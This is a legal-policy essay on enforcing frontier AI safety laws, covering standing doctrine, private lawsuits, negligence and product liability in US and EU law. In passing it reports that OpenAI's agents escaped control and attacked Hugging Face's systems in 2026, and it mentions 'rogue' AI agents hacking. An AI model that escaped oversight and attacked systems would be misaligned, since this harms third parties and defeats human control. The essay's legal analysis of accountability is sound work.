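One reason to leave enforcement to public authorities is to keep dangerous test results secret. A private plaintiff who sued over a weak safety framework would want the developer's results, including details of successful attacks. Criminals and foreign governments would want the same documents, and an attorney general can read them with less risk of a leak. But courts already protect trade secrets by limiting who may see them, and the risk of a leak is a better reason for similar limits in AI cases than for a ban on private lawsuits.

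Private lawsuits could also make safety frameworks worse. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own promises, and if any rival or campaigner could sue over a broken one, the company's lawyers would remove promises specific enough to sue over. This argument is good while developers write their own rules, but it would be weaker under the FRONTIER Act, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every framework.

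The legislature may also have had a political reason to leave out a private right of action. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's law, which passed the state's House unanimously, according to the Daily Herald. Including that right might have reduced the bill's support. If the choice was between public enforcement and no law, the legislature chose well, but this doesn't show that public enforcement is enough.

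The main worry about public enforcement is that an attorney general may do nothing. A case against a rich company can occupy a team of lawyers for years, and an elected official may not want to upset a major employer. Supporters can reply that three state laws impose much the same duties, so if one attorney general ignores a company, the other two could still act. California's willingness to sue OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, also suggests that states don't always protect local companies. The FRONTIER Act would keep several possible enforcers but let the federal government pause the states' cases.

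Outsiders also notice some violations first. The Midas Project found the violation it alleges by comparing OpenAI's framework with how the company released the model. But most of the evidence a private plaintiff would need is secret, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records laws. So a private right of action would work best against missing, late or contradictory public documents, and would rarely expose a loss of control that the company had told nobody about.

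A state could remove part of the problem without giving anyone else the right to sue. It could require the attorney general to tell a complainant within 90 days whether the office had opened a case and, if not, briefly why. The office might object that this would warn a company under investigation, so the law could let it delay the answer in such cases but still require one eventually.

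## Standing: what a private plaintiff must show

Congress can give anyone a private right of action, but a federal court must still dismiss the suit if the plaintiff lacks standing. Suppose Congress amended the FRONTIER Act so that "any person" could collect $1,000 from a developer that had not published its transparency report. Someone who had never used the developer's model and never planned to read the report would have a right of action but probably not standing, because the missing report did not harm them.

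Federal courts apply this rule because Article III of the US Constitution allows them to decide only "cases" and "controversies". State courts and European courts have their own rules.

### Injury, causation and redress

The modern test for standing comes from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff must show an injury that is real, affects her personally, and has either happened or is imminent. The defendant must have caused the injury, rather than someone outside the case acting independently. A judgment in her favour must also be likely to help remedy the injury. General allegations are enough when she files the case, but she later has to support each point with evidence.

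American agencies must consult the Secretary of the Interior or the Secretary of Commerce before funding projects that could endanger protected species. In *Lujan*, wildlife groups challenged the government's decision that this duty did not apply to projects in foreign countries. One member had been to Egypt and hoped to see Nile crocodiles there. Another had been to Sri Lanka and hoped to see elephants and leopards. Both said they would go back, but neither had set a date or bought a ticket. The Court held that these "some day" intentions did not show that any injury was imminent.

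The Endangered Species Act also had a citizen-suit provision, which let members of the public enforce the government's duties. The groups argued that this provision alone gave them standing. The Court disagreed, holding that everyone's interest in seeing the government obey the law is not an injury, and that Congress can't make it one by letting everyone sue.

*Lujan* relaxes the standing requirements for people with a right to a procedure that protects them. Someone who lives beside the site of a planned dam can insist on an environmental study, even if the study might not stop the dam and construction will take years. A duty to assess a model's risks before release is similar, but it is harder to identify the particular people the model puts at risk. The best candidates are probably people who depend on a particular use of it, such as the residents of a town whose water company plans to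 let the model run its pumps.

### When a broken rule harms nobody

TransUnion, a credit reporting company, wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A class of 8,185 people sued it under a federal law that requires reasonable care with credit files. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that only 1,853 of them had standing for this claim. TransUnion had harmed those people's reputations by sending their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false label in their files, but no business had seen it during the period the case covered.

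The majority required a harm similar to one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation. It compared an unseen label to an insulting letter left in a drawer. The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion might send out their reports later, but Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* explains that a mere risk of future harm can't support a claim for damages. It can still support a request for an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe should therefore seek an injunction rather than damages.

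*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is the leading case on how likely a future harm must be. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls to foreign contacts. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the harm was too speculative. It would occur only if the government targeted those contacts, used this law rather than another, got a special court's approval, succeeded in intercepting something, and caught the plaintiffs' own conversations. The Court required a harm that was "certainly impending", though it acknowledged in a footnote that it had required only a "substantial risk" in some cases. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, it said that either was enough.

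A typical AI claim depends on a similar chain of events. A developer skips a safety test that would have revealed a danger and led the developer to fix it. A criminal then exploits the danger, and the attack hurts the plaintiff. A judge who follows *Clapper* will want evidence for each step.

A plaintiff can't create standing by paying to avoid a speculative harm. The Court held this in *Clapper*, where some of the plaintiffs had flown abroad to avoid using the telephone. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), it applied similar reasoning to organisations that spend money opposing a defendant's actions. A watchdog like the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, therefore couldn't get standing just by paying its staff to study safety frameworks.

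### A report that arrives late

The closest case to a lawsuit over a late AI safety framework is *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). Federal law required a small Chicago steel company to file yearly reports on its hazardous chemicals, partly so that local people and emergency services could prepare for accidents. The company had filed none since the requirement began in 1988. In 1995 an environmental group gave it the required 60 days' notice of a lawsuit. The company quickly filed every overdue report, but the group sued anyway.

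The Supreme Court held that the group had no standing because nothing it asked for would make up for the delay. A declaration that the company had broken the law would not help, since nobody denied it. Penalties of up to $25,000 a day would go to the US Treasury. The group also wanted its legal costs, but a plaintiff cannot get standing by seeking the cost of the lawsuit itself. Inspecting the company's records might have prevented future violations, but the group had not claimed that any were coming.

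A private right of action with the same notice rule would work badly for AI safety frameworks. A developer whose framework was a year overdue could publish it on day 59 and avoid the lawsuit. An attorney general could still seek a penalty for the year's delay, but a private plaintiff in federal court could not, unless she showed that the developer was likely to be late again.

Justice Stevens thought the Court misunderstood redress. The majority accepted that penalties might count as redress if the company paid them to the group. Stevens argued that punishing a company makes it less likely to repeat the harm, and asked why even "a peppercorn" paid to the group would count when a large fine paid to the Treasury would not. His objection is a good one, and it suggests that Congress could give successful plaintiffs part of the penalty, or let them sue on the government's behalf for a share, as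 fraud law does. Under the first option, a plaintiff would still have to show after *TransUnion* that the delay had harmed her.

### Penalties for a violation that continues

Two years later, the Court allowed a citizen suit for penalties that went to the Treasury. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company had put too much mercury into a South Carolina river 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When environmental groups gave notice that they would sue, the company asked the state to sue it first. The company's lawyer wrote the state's complaint, and the company paid the filing fee. The state and the company settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A judge found that the state had not pursued the case diligently, let the groups continue, and imposed a penalty of $405,800.

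The Supreme Court held that penalties can help a plaintiff by deterring a violation that is still going on when she sues. It distinguished *Steel Co.*, in which the violation had already ended. A plaintiff would therefore have a much stronger claim to standing against an AI developer that still has no framework than against one that produced its framework late.

*Laidlaw* also helps plaintiffs show injury. The trial judge found no proof that the mercury had harmed the environment, but the Court asked whether the plaintiffs had been harmed. One man who lived half a mile from the plant wanted to fish where he had fished as a boy, and he stayed away because of the pollution. The Court counted this as an injury because his fear was reasonable and had changed what he did. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* had also changed their behaviour, but they couldn't show that anyone was listening to them, whereas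 everyone in *Laidlaw* agreed that the company was breaking its permit.

A hospital could make a similar argument if it stopped using a model because the developer refused to publish a required safety report. The hospital would have a real loss and a sensible reason for stopping. An ordinary citizen who felt less safe but did nothing differently would have a much weaker case.

### Information that the law owes to everyone

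A plaintiff may not need to show physical danger if the law entitles her to information. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted a lobbying group, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, to disclose its donors and campaign spending. The Commission decided that the disclosure law did not cover the group. The Supreme Court held that the voters could challenge this decision because the lack of information made it harder for them to judge candidates, even though every other voter lacked the same information.

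*TransUnion* made such claims harder. All 8,185 class members complained that the company had sent them information in the wrong format, but only Sergio Ramirez, the named plaintiff, had shown that this harmed him. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) says the decision narrowed informational injury. But *Akins* is still good law, and a year after *TransUnion* the D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, applied it to plaintiffs who wanted spending records from Hillary Clinton's campaign and an allied group.

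These cases suggest that the most promising federal lawsuit a future AI law could authorise is one to obtain information that a developer has unlawfully failed to publish. Suppose the law requires a developer to publish its test results and lets people sue if it doesn't. A researcher who compares such results for a living asks the court to order publication. She lacks information the law entitles the public to, she can explain how she would use it, and the order would give it to her. The developer could reply that *Akins* was about voting, which the Court called the most basic of political rights, and that *Steel Co.* left open whether missing safety reports cause an injury at all. The researcher's argument still seems better, at least if she can point to work that she can't do without the results.

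This approach wouldn't cover the confidential incident reports and summaries of internal risk. If a developer doesn't send these to the state, the public hasn't lost any information it had a legal right to see.

### Can a small risk be an injury?

Standing to sue over catastrophic risk depends mostly on whether a chance of future harm counts as an injury now. The most useful precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). EPA had allowed farmers and others to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer. The Council, which had nearly 500,000 members, challenged the rule. Its expert expected the new production of methyl bromide to cause more than ten deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

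The court first dismissed the case because the yearly risk to any member was trivial. Then EPA's own expert explained that it made more sense to measure the risk over a lifetime. On that basis, each person's chance of a nonfatal skin cancer was 1 in 200,000 according to the industry, or 1 in 129,000 according to EPA. The judges changed their minds. They inferred that two to four of the group's members would get cancer because of the rule, and this was enough for standing. (The group then lost the case for a different reason.)

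The choice of period shouldn't have mattered so much, because the same people get cancer either way. A lifetime risk of 1 in 200,000, spread over 80 years, is about 1 in 16 million a year, which sounds negligible. The court avoided the harder question of whether judges should use numbers at all. It also noted that federal appeals courts disagreed about how large a risk has to be for standing.

The same court soon became stricter. The D.C. Circuit (2007) heard a challenge to a rule on tyre-pressure warnings from Public Citizen, a consumer group that thought the rule would leave its members more likely to crash. Judge Kavanaugh, who later wrote *TransUnion*, required the group to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. The D.C. Circuit (2008) then dismissed the challenge because the group's statistics did not meet this test.

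The Supreme Court added another difficulty in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). It refused to assume that an organisation with about 700,000 members must include someone whom a forestry rule would affect, and required the group to identify a particular person. Bradford Mank, a law professor, had read this as a rejection of standing based on probability. In his 2010 paper *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, he wrote that he had somewhat changed his view of the decision's implications for the methyl bromide case. The two cases can plausibly be reconciled because nobody in *Summers* knew which members, if any, would visit the affected forests, whereas everyone under a thinner ozone layer faces some extra risk, so any member could have been the named plaintiff in the methyl bromide case.

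### The collider that might destroy the Earth

In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would destroy the Earth. They argued that the American government, which had helped pay for the collider, should first have studied its environmental effects. The court dismissed the case (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008).

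In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It found that one of the men, Walter Wagner, had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear is not an injury. He would have lost on causation and redress as well. CERN, the European organisation that built and ran the collider, was not properly before the court, and the American government did not control it, so an order against the government wouldn't have stopped the experiments.

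According to Tan, the government had also argued that the danger wasn't personal to the plaintiffs, since the collider could harm them only by destroying the whole world. The Ninth Circuit was right not to adopt this argument, because it would mean that a company could be sued for endangering a village but not for endangering the planet. The ruling isn't binding precedent, but other judges would probably find its reasoning on speculative fears persuasive.

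*Sancho* would be easier to distinguish in a case against an AI developer over its own model, because the developer would be in court and could obey an order. The plaintiff would mainly have to show that the danger was more than speculation.

### Two AI catastrophes

Suppose a model creates a yearly 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people at random in the United States, which has about 330 million inhabitants. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year, so each person's yearly risk is about 3 in 10 billion. Over 80 years, the risk adds up to about 1 in 41 million, about 200 times smaller than the risk in the methyl bromide case. A court would almost certainly call that risk trivial.

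The result changes if the danger falls on fewer people. Suppose the same attack would kill 1,000 of the 20,000 people in one town by poisoning its water. Each resident's risk is 1 in 10,000 multiplied by 1 in 20, or 1 in 200,000 per year. In the methyl bromide case, a risk of 1 in 200,000 over a whole lifetime was enough. Only the townspeople have a realistic claim, even though the expected number of deaths is the same in both versions.

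Now suppose a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of human extinction. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it is also 1 in 1,000. That is 200 times the methyl bromide risk, which was a risk of nonfatal cancer rather than death.

Under *Akins*, a widely shared harm can still be an injury if it is concrete, as death is. The number of people a catastrophe would threaten therefore does not by itself keep them out of federal court. Justice Kennedy wrote in *Lujan* that "it does not matter how many persons have been injured", provided the plaintiff is one of them. The Supreme Court quoted him in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) when it let Massachusetts sue over climate change, although it also gave Massachusetts special treatment as a state. The cases that reject "generalised grievances" mostly concern people whose only complaint is that the government broke the law.

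A developer would have a better argument from how the risk is distributed. The table compares the dangers for an organisation with 500,000 members across the country.

| Danger | Risk to each member | Members expected to suffer | Chance that any member suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, over a lifetime | 1 in 200,000 | 2.5 | About 92 percent |
| Attack that kills 1,000 Americans, in one year | 3 in 10 billion | 0.00015 | About 1 in 13,000 |
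| Extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the methyl bromide case, it was nearly certain that some member of the organisation would get cancer, even though nobody knew who, whereas the most likely outcome by far with extinction risk is that no member is harmed. A judge could therefore treat the first as an injury to a member not yet identified and the second as only a possibility. The methyl bromide opinion supports both sides, because the court called the individual risk sufficient but also pointed to the two to four members expected to get cancer.

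The individual risk seems the better test, because a person who faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of death is in the same danger whether or not her neighbours would die with her. Still, a court that required a "substantial probability" of harm might decide that 1 in 1,000 was too low, however many people shared the risk, and *Clapper* would support that decision.

### Proving the probability

The more basic problem is supporting the figure of 1 in 1,000. In the methyl bromide case, both sides relied on the same quantitative model, which EPA's expert had built. Scientists could check their predictions against measurements of ozone, radiation and cancer rates, but there are no past extinctions by AI to check a prediction against. Researchers' opinions are some evidence. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes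 extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent. But a judge could reasonably ask what those opinions were based on and why the experts disagreed so much.

The plaintiff also has to prove how much the defendant's violation adds to the risk, not how dangerous AI is in general. Suppose the total risk is 1 in 1,000, one developer's models account for a fifth of it, and a safety test that the developer illegally skipped would have reduced its share by a tenth. The violation then adds 1 in 50,000 to everyone's risk of death, which is still four times the methyl bromide figure. But all three inputs are guesses, and a sceptical judge could deny standing by rejecting any one of them.

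Redress raises a similar problem, because the developer could argue that an order against one company won't help if a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month. The plaintiff has a good reply in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where the Court accepted that a measure can be worth ordering even if it reduces only part of a worldwide danger. That reply is weaker if the rival's model would fully replace the defendant's.

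The plaintiff's best evidence would be the developer's own tests, if they showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Such results would be much stronger evidence than a survey. If they were confidential, she might obtain them by demanding documents during the lawsuit, but only if the case got past the developer's initial motion to dismiss.

A law that required developers to publish numerical estimates of catastrophic risk would make standing much easier to prove, but developers would have reason to oppose it or to publish very low numbers. A regulator could also help plaintiffs by publishing its own estimates, as the EPA does for pollution.

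None of this affects people a model has already harmed. Hugging Face, for example, could easily show an injury because OpenAI's escaped agents attacked its systems.

### State courts have their own rules

Article III's standing requirement doesn't apply to state courts. In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), taxpayers and a teachers' association sued in an Arizona court over state mineral leases. The Supreme Court thought the plaintiffs wouldn't have had standing in federal court, but the state court was free to hear them, even though the case turned on federal law. The mining companies that lost could appeal to the Supreme Court because the state court's judgment had injured them. A company that lost an AI case in state court could do the same if the case involved federal law.

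The three states with AI safety laws differ a good deal.

California's constitution doesn't limit courts to "cases" or "controversies", so standing depends largely on the statute behind the claim. The unfair competition law, for example, requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. In *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), an appeals court required a concrete injury for a claim about a credit check, but other California courts have since let plaintiffs sue under a debt collection law without one.

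California's standing rules are looser for suits to make an official perform a clear public duty, which a resident can often bring simply as a member of the public. For example, if the Department of Technology skipped its yearly recommendation on SB 53's definitions, a resident could probably ask a court to order one. She couldn't get an order telling the Attorney General to sue a developer, because the Attorney General has discretion over whether to sue.

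New York is the least promising state for a plaintiff who fears a disaster that would affect everyone. In *Society of Plastics Industry v. County of Suffolk* (1991), its highest court required people who challenge land-use and environmental decisions to show a harm different from the public's. Many people can meet this test at once. In *Sierra Club v. Village of Painted Post* (2015), the court allowed a man to sue over noisy trains, although his neighbours heard them too. The residents of the town with the poisoned water might therefore pass. If a court applied the test to AI, someone who feared extinction would have trouble passing it, because extinction would harm everyone in the same way.

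Illinois requires a "distinct and palpable" injury, but the state's Supreme Court said in *Greer v. Illinois Housing Development Authority* (1988) that its standing rules tend to be more liberal than the federal ones. Illinois also requires the defendant to show that the plaintiff lacks standing, which would help plaintiffs in AI cases, since the developer holds most of the evidence. But in *Petta v. Christie Business Holdings* (2025), the court held that a patient couldn't seek damages over a data breach that had only increased the risk of someone misusing her information.

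State standing rules can't revive a claim that the legislature has ruled out, as New York and Illinois have done in their AI laws. They would matter if a legislature later allowed private claims, or if Congress created one that people could bring in state courts. A developer could move such a claim to federal court, but if the plaintiff lacked standing there, the federal court would normally send the case back rather than dismiss it. Justice Thomas warned in *TransUnion* that, for this reason, the company's victory might just move similar lawsuits to state courts.

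### Harm to everyone in the EU courts

The EU's own courts are the hardest place to bring a case over a danger that everyone shares. Under the EU treaties, a private person can normally challenge an EU measure that is not addressed to her only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to her. In *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), a German company that imported clementines challenged the European Commission's refusal to let West Germany lower its import duty. The Court of Justice held that the decision did not concern the company individually, because anyone could start importing clementines. To be individually concerned, a plaintiff must have some characteristic or situation that sets her apart from everyone else.

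In *Carvalho v. Parliament and Council* (2021), the Court of Justice applied this test to climate change. Families from several European countries, Kenya and Fiji, together with an association of young Sami people in Sweden, argued that the EU's target of cutting greenhouse gases by 40 percent by 2030 was too weak and should be 50 to 60 percent. Some had already suffered from droughts or fires. They pointed out that under *Plaumann*, the more people a measure harms, the fewer can challenge it. The court rejected the case. It accepted that climate change may affect each person differently, but held that this did not make the EU's climate laws of individual concern to any of them, since otherwise almost anyone could meet the test.

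In an American court, a plaintiff who feared extinction would lose mainly because she couldn't prove how likely it was. EU courts would reject her case under *Plaumann* even if she could prove this.

Suppose the Commission decides that a powerful model doesn't pose systemic risk under the AI Act. A person who thinks the model could kill her can't challenge that decision, because it affects her in the same way as everyone else. The model's provider could challenge the opposite decision in court, because it would be addressed to the provider. Under an exception in the treaties, a person can also challenge some general regulations if they concern her directly and need no further measures to take effect. That might help a company challenge a rule about its models, but it would seldom help a member of the public, because the rule wouldn't directly change her legal position.

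*Plaumann* applies only to challenges to EU measures in the EU's own courts. National courts decide who may sue a company or a government under national law, and some are much more generous. In 2019, for example, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that made the Netherlands cut its emissions faster, in a case the environmental foundation Urgenda had brought on behalf of the country's residents. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, refused to hear four elderly women's individual complaints about climate change but accepted one from their association. A court worried about millions of AI lawsuits could likewise hear one suitable organisation instead of many individuals.

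### Are these rules justified?

The separation of powers provides a serious defence of the American rules. Justice Scalia argued in *Lujan* that protecting the public interest is a job for Congress and the President. The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and judges would take over much of that duty if anyone could sue over any violation. Voters can remove a president who enforces a law badly, but not a federal judge. Justice Kennedy added that people with a real stake give courts better facts to work with.

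This defence is convincing when a plaintiff wants a court to supervise the government. Suppose someone asked a judge to order the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. The Secretary might know that a suspension would shut down hospitals' software, or that the developer was already fixing the problem. The judge would have to weigh such facts using only what the two sides chose to present.

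That argument is less convincing when Congress has authorized a plaintiff to sue a company for breaking a clear rule. The majority in *Laidlaw* noted that the Department of Justice had supported the citizen suit from the start. The government could also block such suits by bringing its own case, or join them and give its views. In *Steel Co.*, Justice Stevens noted that private people regularly prosecuted crimes in England and early America, even though all they gained from a conviction was seeing the offender punished. It's hard to believe that the framers thought courts had no power to hear such cases.

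The dissenting justices in *TransUnion* thought the majority was taking power from Congress. Justice Thomas argued that people had historically been able to sue merely because their own legal rights were violated, as the Federalist Society explains. On this view, TransUnion owed each class member a duty of care and broke it 8,185 times. Justice Kagan wrote that the decision turned standing "from a doctrine of judicial modesty into a tool of judicial aggrandizement", according to Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion*.

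The dissenters have the better argument about duties that a company owes to particular people. Their argument is weaker for AI safety frameworks, because a developer owes those to the public as a whole, and Thomas distinguished private rights from public ones. A legislature that wants private lawsuits to survive in federal court should therefore specify whom a missing document harms. Justice Kennedy similarly wrote in *Lujan* that Congress must at least identify the injury and connect it to the people who may sue. An AI law could give customers and independent evaluators a right to a developer's test results, and let them ask a court to order publication while the results are still missing.

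## Private lawsuits against AI developers under other laws

Someone who can't sue a developer for breaking an AI safety law may still be able to sue if the developer deceived her or its model injured her. California's SB 53 preserves these claims, because the duties it imposes "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

### California's Unfair Competition Law

This law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice is "unlawful" if it violates almost any other law, so a private plaintiff can use it to sue over violations of a statute that doesn't itself give her a right to sue. She can ask for an injunction or her money back, but not for damages.

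The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). A federal law required banks to disclose certain information about their accounts, and for ten years customers could sue over violations. After Congress repealed that right, customers sued Bank of America under California's Unfair Competition Law. The bank argued that they were reviving a claim Congress had abolished. The court disagreed, because the customers were using the federal law only to define what was unlawful, and Congress had kept a clause preserving consistent state laws. To block such a suit, another provision must "actually 'bar'" it or clearly permit the conduct.

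Since 2004, private plaintiffs have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the same court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even though the locks worked.

Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for a chatbot because its developer announced that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer's own tests show that it can. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so the announcement is probably unlawful. If she can prove that she wouldn't have subscribed otherwise, she can show that the statement cost her money. The developer will reply that people choose chatbots for their abilities, which is usually true.

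No court seems to have ruled on whether a customer can base a claim under another law on a violation of SB 53. The developer would point out that only the Attorney General may sue for SB 53's penalty, and that the legislature expressly gave whistleblowers, but not customers, a right to sue. The law firm Seyfarth read *Rose* and a companion case as blocking claims where the legislature specifically meant to rule out private suits (*California Supreme Court Decides Critical Private-Right-Of-Action Issues*, 2013).

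The customer has the better argument. The word "only" in SB 53 restricts who may collect the penalty, but she wants a refund. California's legislature also knows how to prevent claims like hers, since it barred plaintiffs from using its 2018 consumer privacy law to support private claims under other laws, but it included no such bar in SB 53.

A class action could cost the developer much more than the state's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If a million people each paid $240 for a year and a court decided that the false statement had inflated the price by $24, the refunds would total $24 million. Customers could also sue small frontier developers, which must obey the ban on false statements but don't face SB 53's penalty.

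The customer may not need SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law separately forbids statements that are likely to deceive the public. Basing the suit on an SB 53 violation would matter more when the violation deceives nobody, as with a late incident report, but such violations rarely cost a customer money. Someone who fears the model but has never paid for it can't sue under this law.

### Negligence and the developer's own promises

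An injured person can sue a developer for negligence without being its customer. She must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that the carelessness caused her injury. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the patient's family would have to show that reasonable precautions on the developer's part would have prevented the attack. The criminal's involvement wouldn't necessarily excuse the developer, because a company can be liable for failing to guard against a crime it should have foreseen.

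Negligence law compensates people for injuries and damaged property much more readily than for lost income. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a huge gas leak drove away their customers. A shop that lost a week's sales because an AI cyberattack closed its bank would face the same problem if it sued the AI's developer.

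A developer's violation of a statute can help prove negligence. California courts presume negligence if the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

This rule could matter under SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. If a developer promises in its framework to test for hacking ability before every release and then skips the test, it has broken the statute. The patient's family could argue that the presumption applies. The developer would answer that SB 53 is a transparency law, and that the legislature never decided that this test was necessary. The legislature's findings support both sides. They describe the aim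 as "more transparency" but add that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

Even without the presumption, the framework would be useful evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's own driving rules. A jury could likewise treat a developer's framework as evidence of which precautions were practical. The FRONTIER Act would add to this evidence by requiring large developers to publish yearly audit reports that describe material departures from their frameworks, though developers could redact the reports.

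A developer that followed its framework could show the same document to the jury in its defence, along with evidence that its competitors took similar precautions. This would help but wouldn't settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although most of the industry didn't supply them either. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes safe harbours that some states are considering, which would shield companies that follow recognised risk management practices. That could encourage good practice, but only if the practices address the danger that caused the harm.

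### Is a model a product?

Manufacturers are liable for injuries from defective products even if they were careful, and in California bystanders as well as buyers can sue. American courts are still deciding whether AI counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a federal judge allowed her product liability claim to proceed in 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

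Proving a defect can be hard when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. To address this, a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophes, as the law already does for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting. Another of the group's model bills (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would declare frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model.

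Hidden evidence is a smaller problem than this argument implies. Plaintiffs can demand a developer's documents once a lawsuit gets past its first stage. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California plaintiff who shows that a product's design caused her injury can make the manufacturer prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Strict liability would still help people in states without this rule, and people injured by a model whose developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

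### The AI LEAD Act and other bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on the day California's governor signed SB 53. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* presents the AI LEAD Act as a way to hold AI companies accountable without stopping innovation.

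A plaintiff could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. To prove a design defect, the plaintiff would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design. A developer couldn't use its contracts to avoid liability.

The bill would also give safety laws more weight in lawsuits. A system that violates an applicable product safety statute would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. The patient's family could argue that SB 53 is such a statute. The developer would reply that SB 53 regulates companies and their paperwork, not the design of models. A clearer definition of "product safety statute" would avoid this dispute.

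If someone removes an open-weight model's safeguards and this change alone causes the harm, the developer isn't strictly liable, though the victim could still argue that the developer was careless to publish weights that people could alter so easily. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the victim can instead sue the company that used the model. An American business that builds a product on a Chinese open-weight model might therefore have to pay for harm caused by the model's defects.

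The AI LEAD Act was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King had joined as cosponsors in March, according to PolicyRisk. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 prompted more proposals. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Hawley said the bill would cover companies that recklessly design agents and users who recklessly deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill might add little for someone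 who can already sue under state law. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the senators that state injury law could adapt to AI but urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

U.S. Representative Lori Trahan drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Her cosponsorship of the FRONTIER Act, reported by Ripon Advance, suggests that she doesn't regard federal safety duties as a substitute for lawsuits.

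### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still debating whether it is one. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, unless a later update substantially changes the model.

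The new directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim uses the property only for work, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work at all. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, couldn't have used the directive even if the attack had happened a year later.

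Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose documents. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A violation of the AI Act's safety requirements could therefore help an injured person prove a defect, although the AI Act itself gives her no claim for damages.

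The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer creates or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". A student who shares a model for free is therefore not liable under the directive. If a company then builds that model into a medical device, a patient harmed by the device can sue the company.

A large company that gives away a model's weights is a harder case. The directive's recitals treat software as commercial if the supplier charges for it, or asks for personal data in return and uses that data for more than security and compatibility. A company that does neither could claim the exclusion. A victim could reply that the company published the weights to attract customers to its paid services, and that the recitals only give examples of commercial activity. The victim's reading fits the directive's purpose better, but a court could rule for either side.

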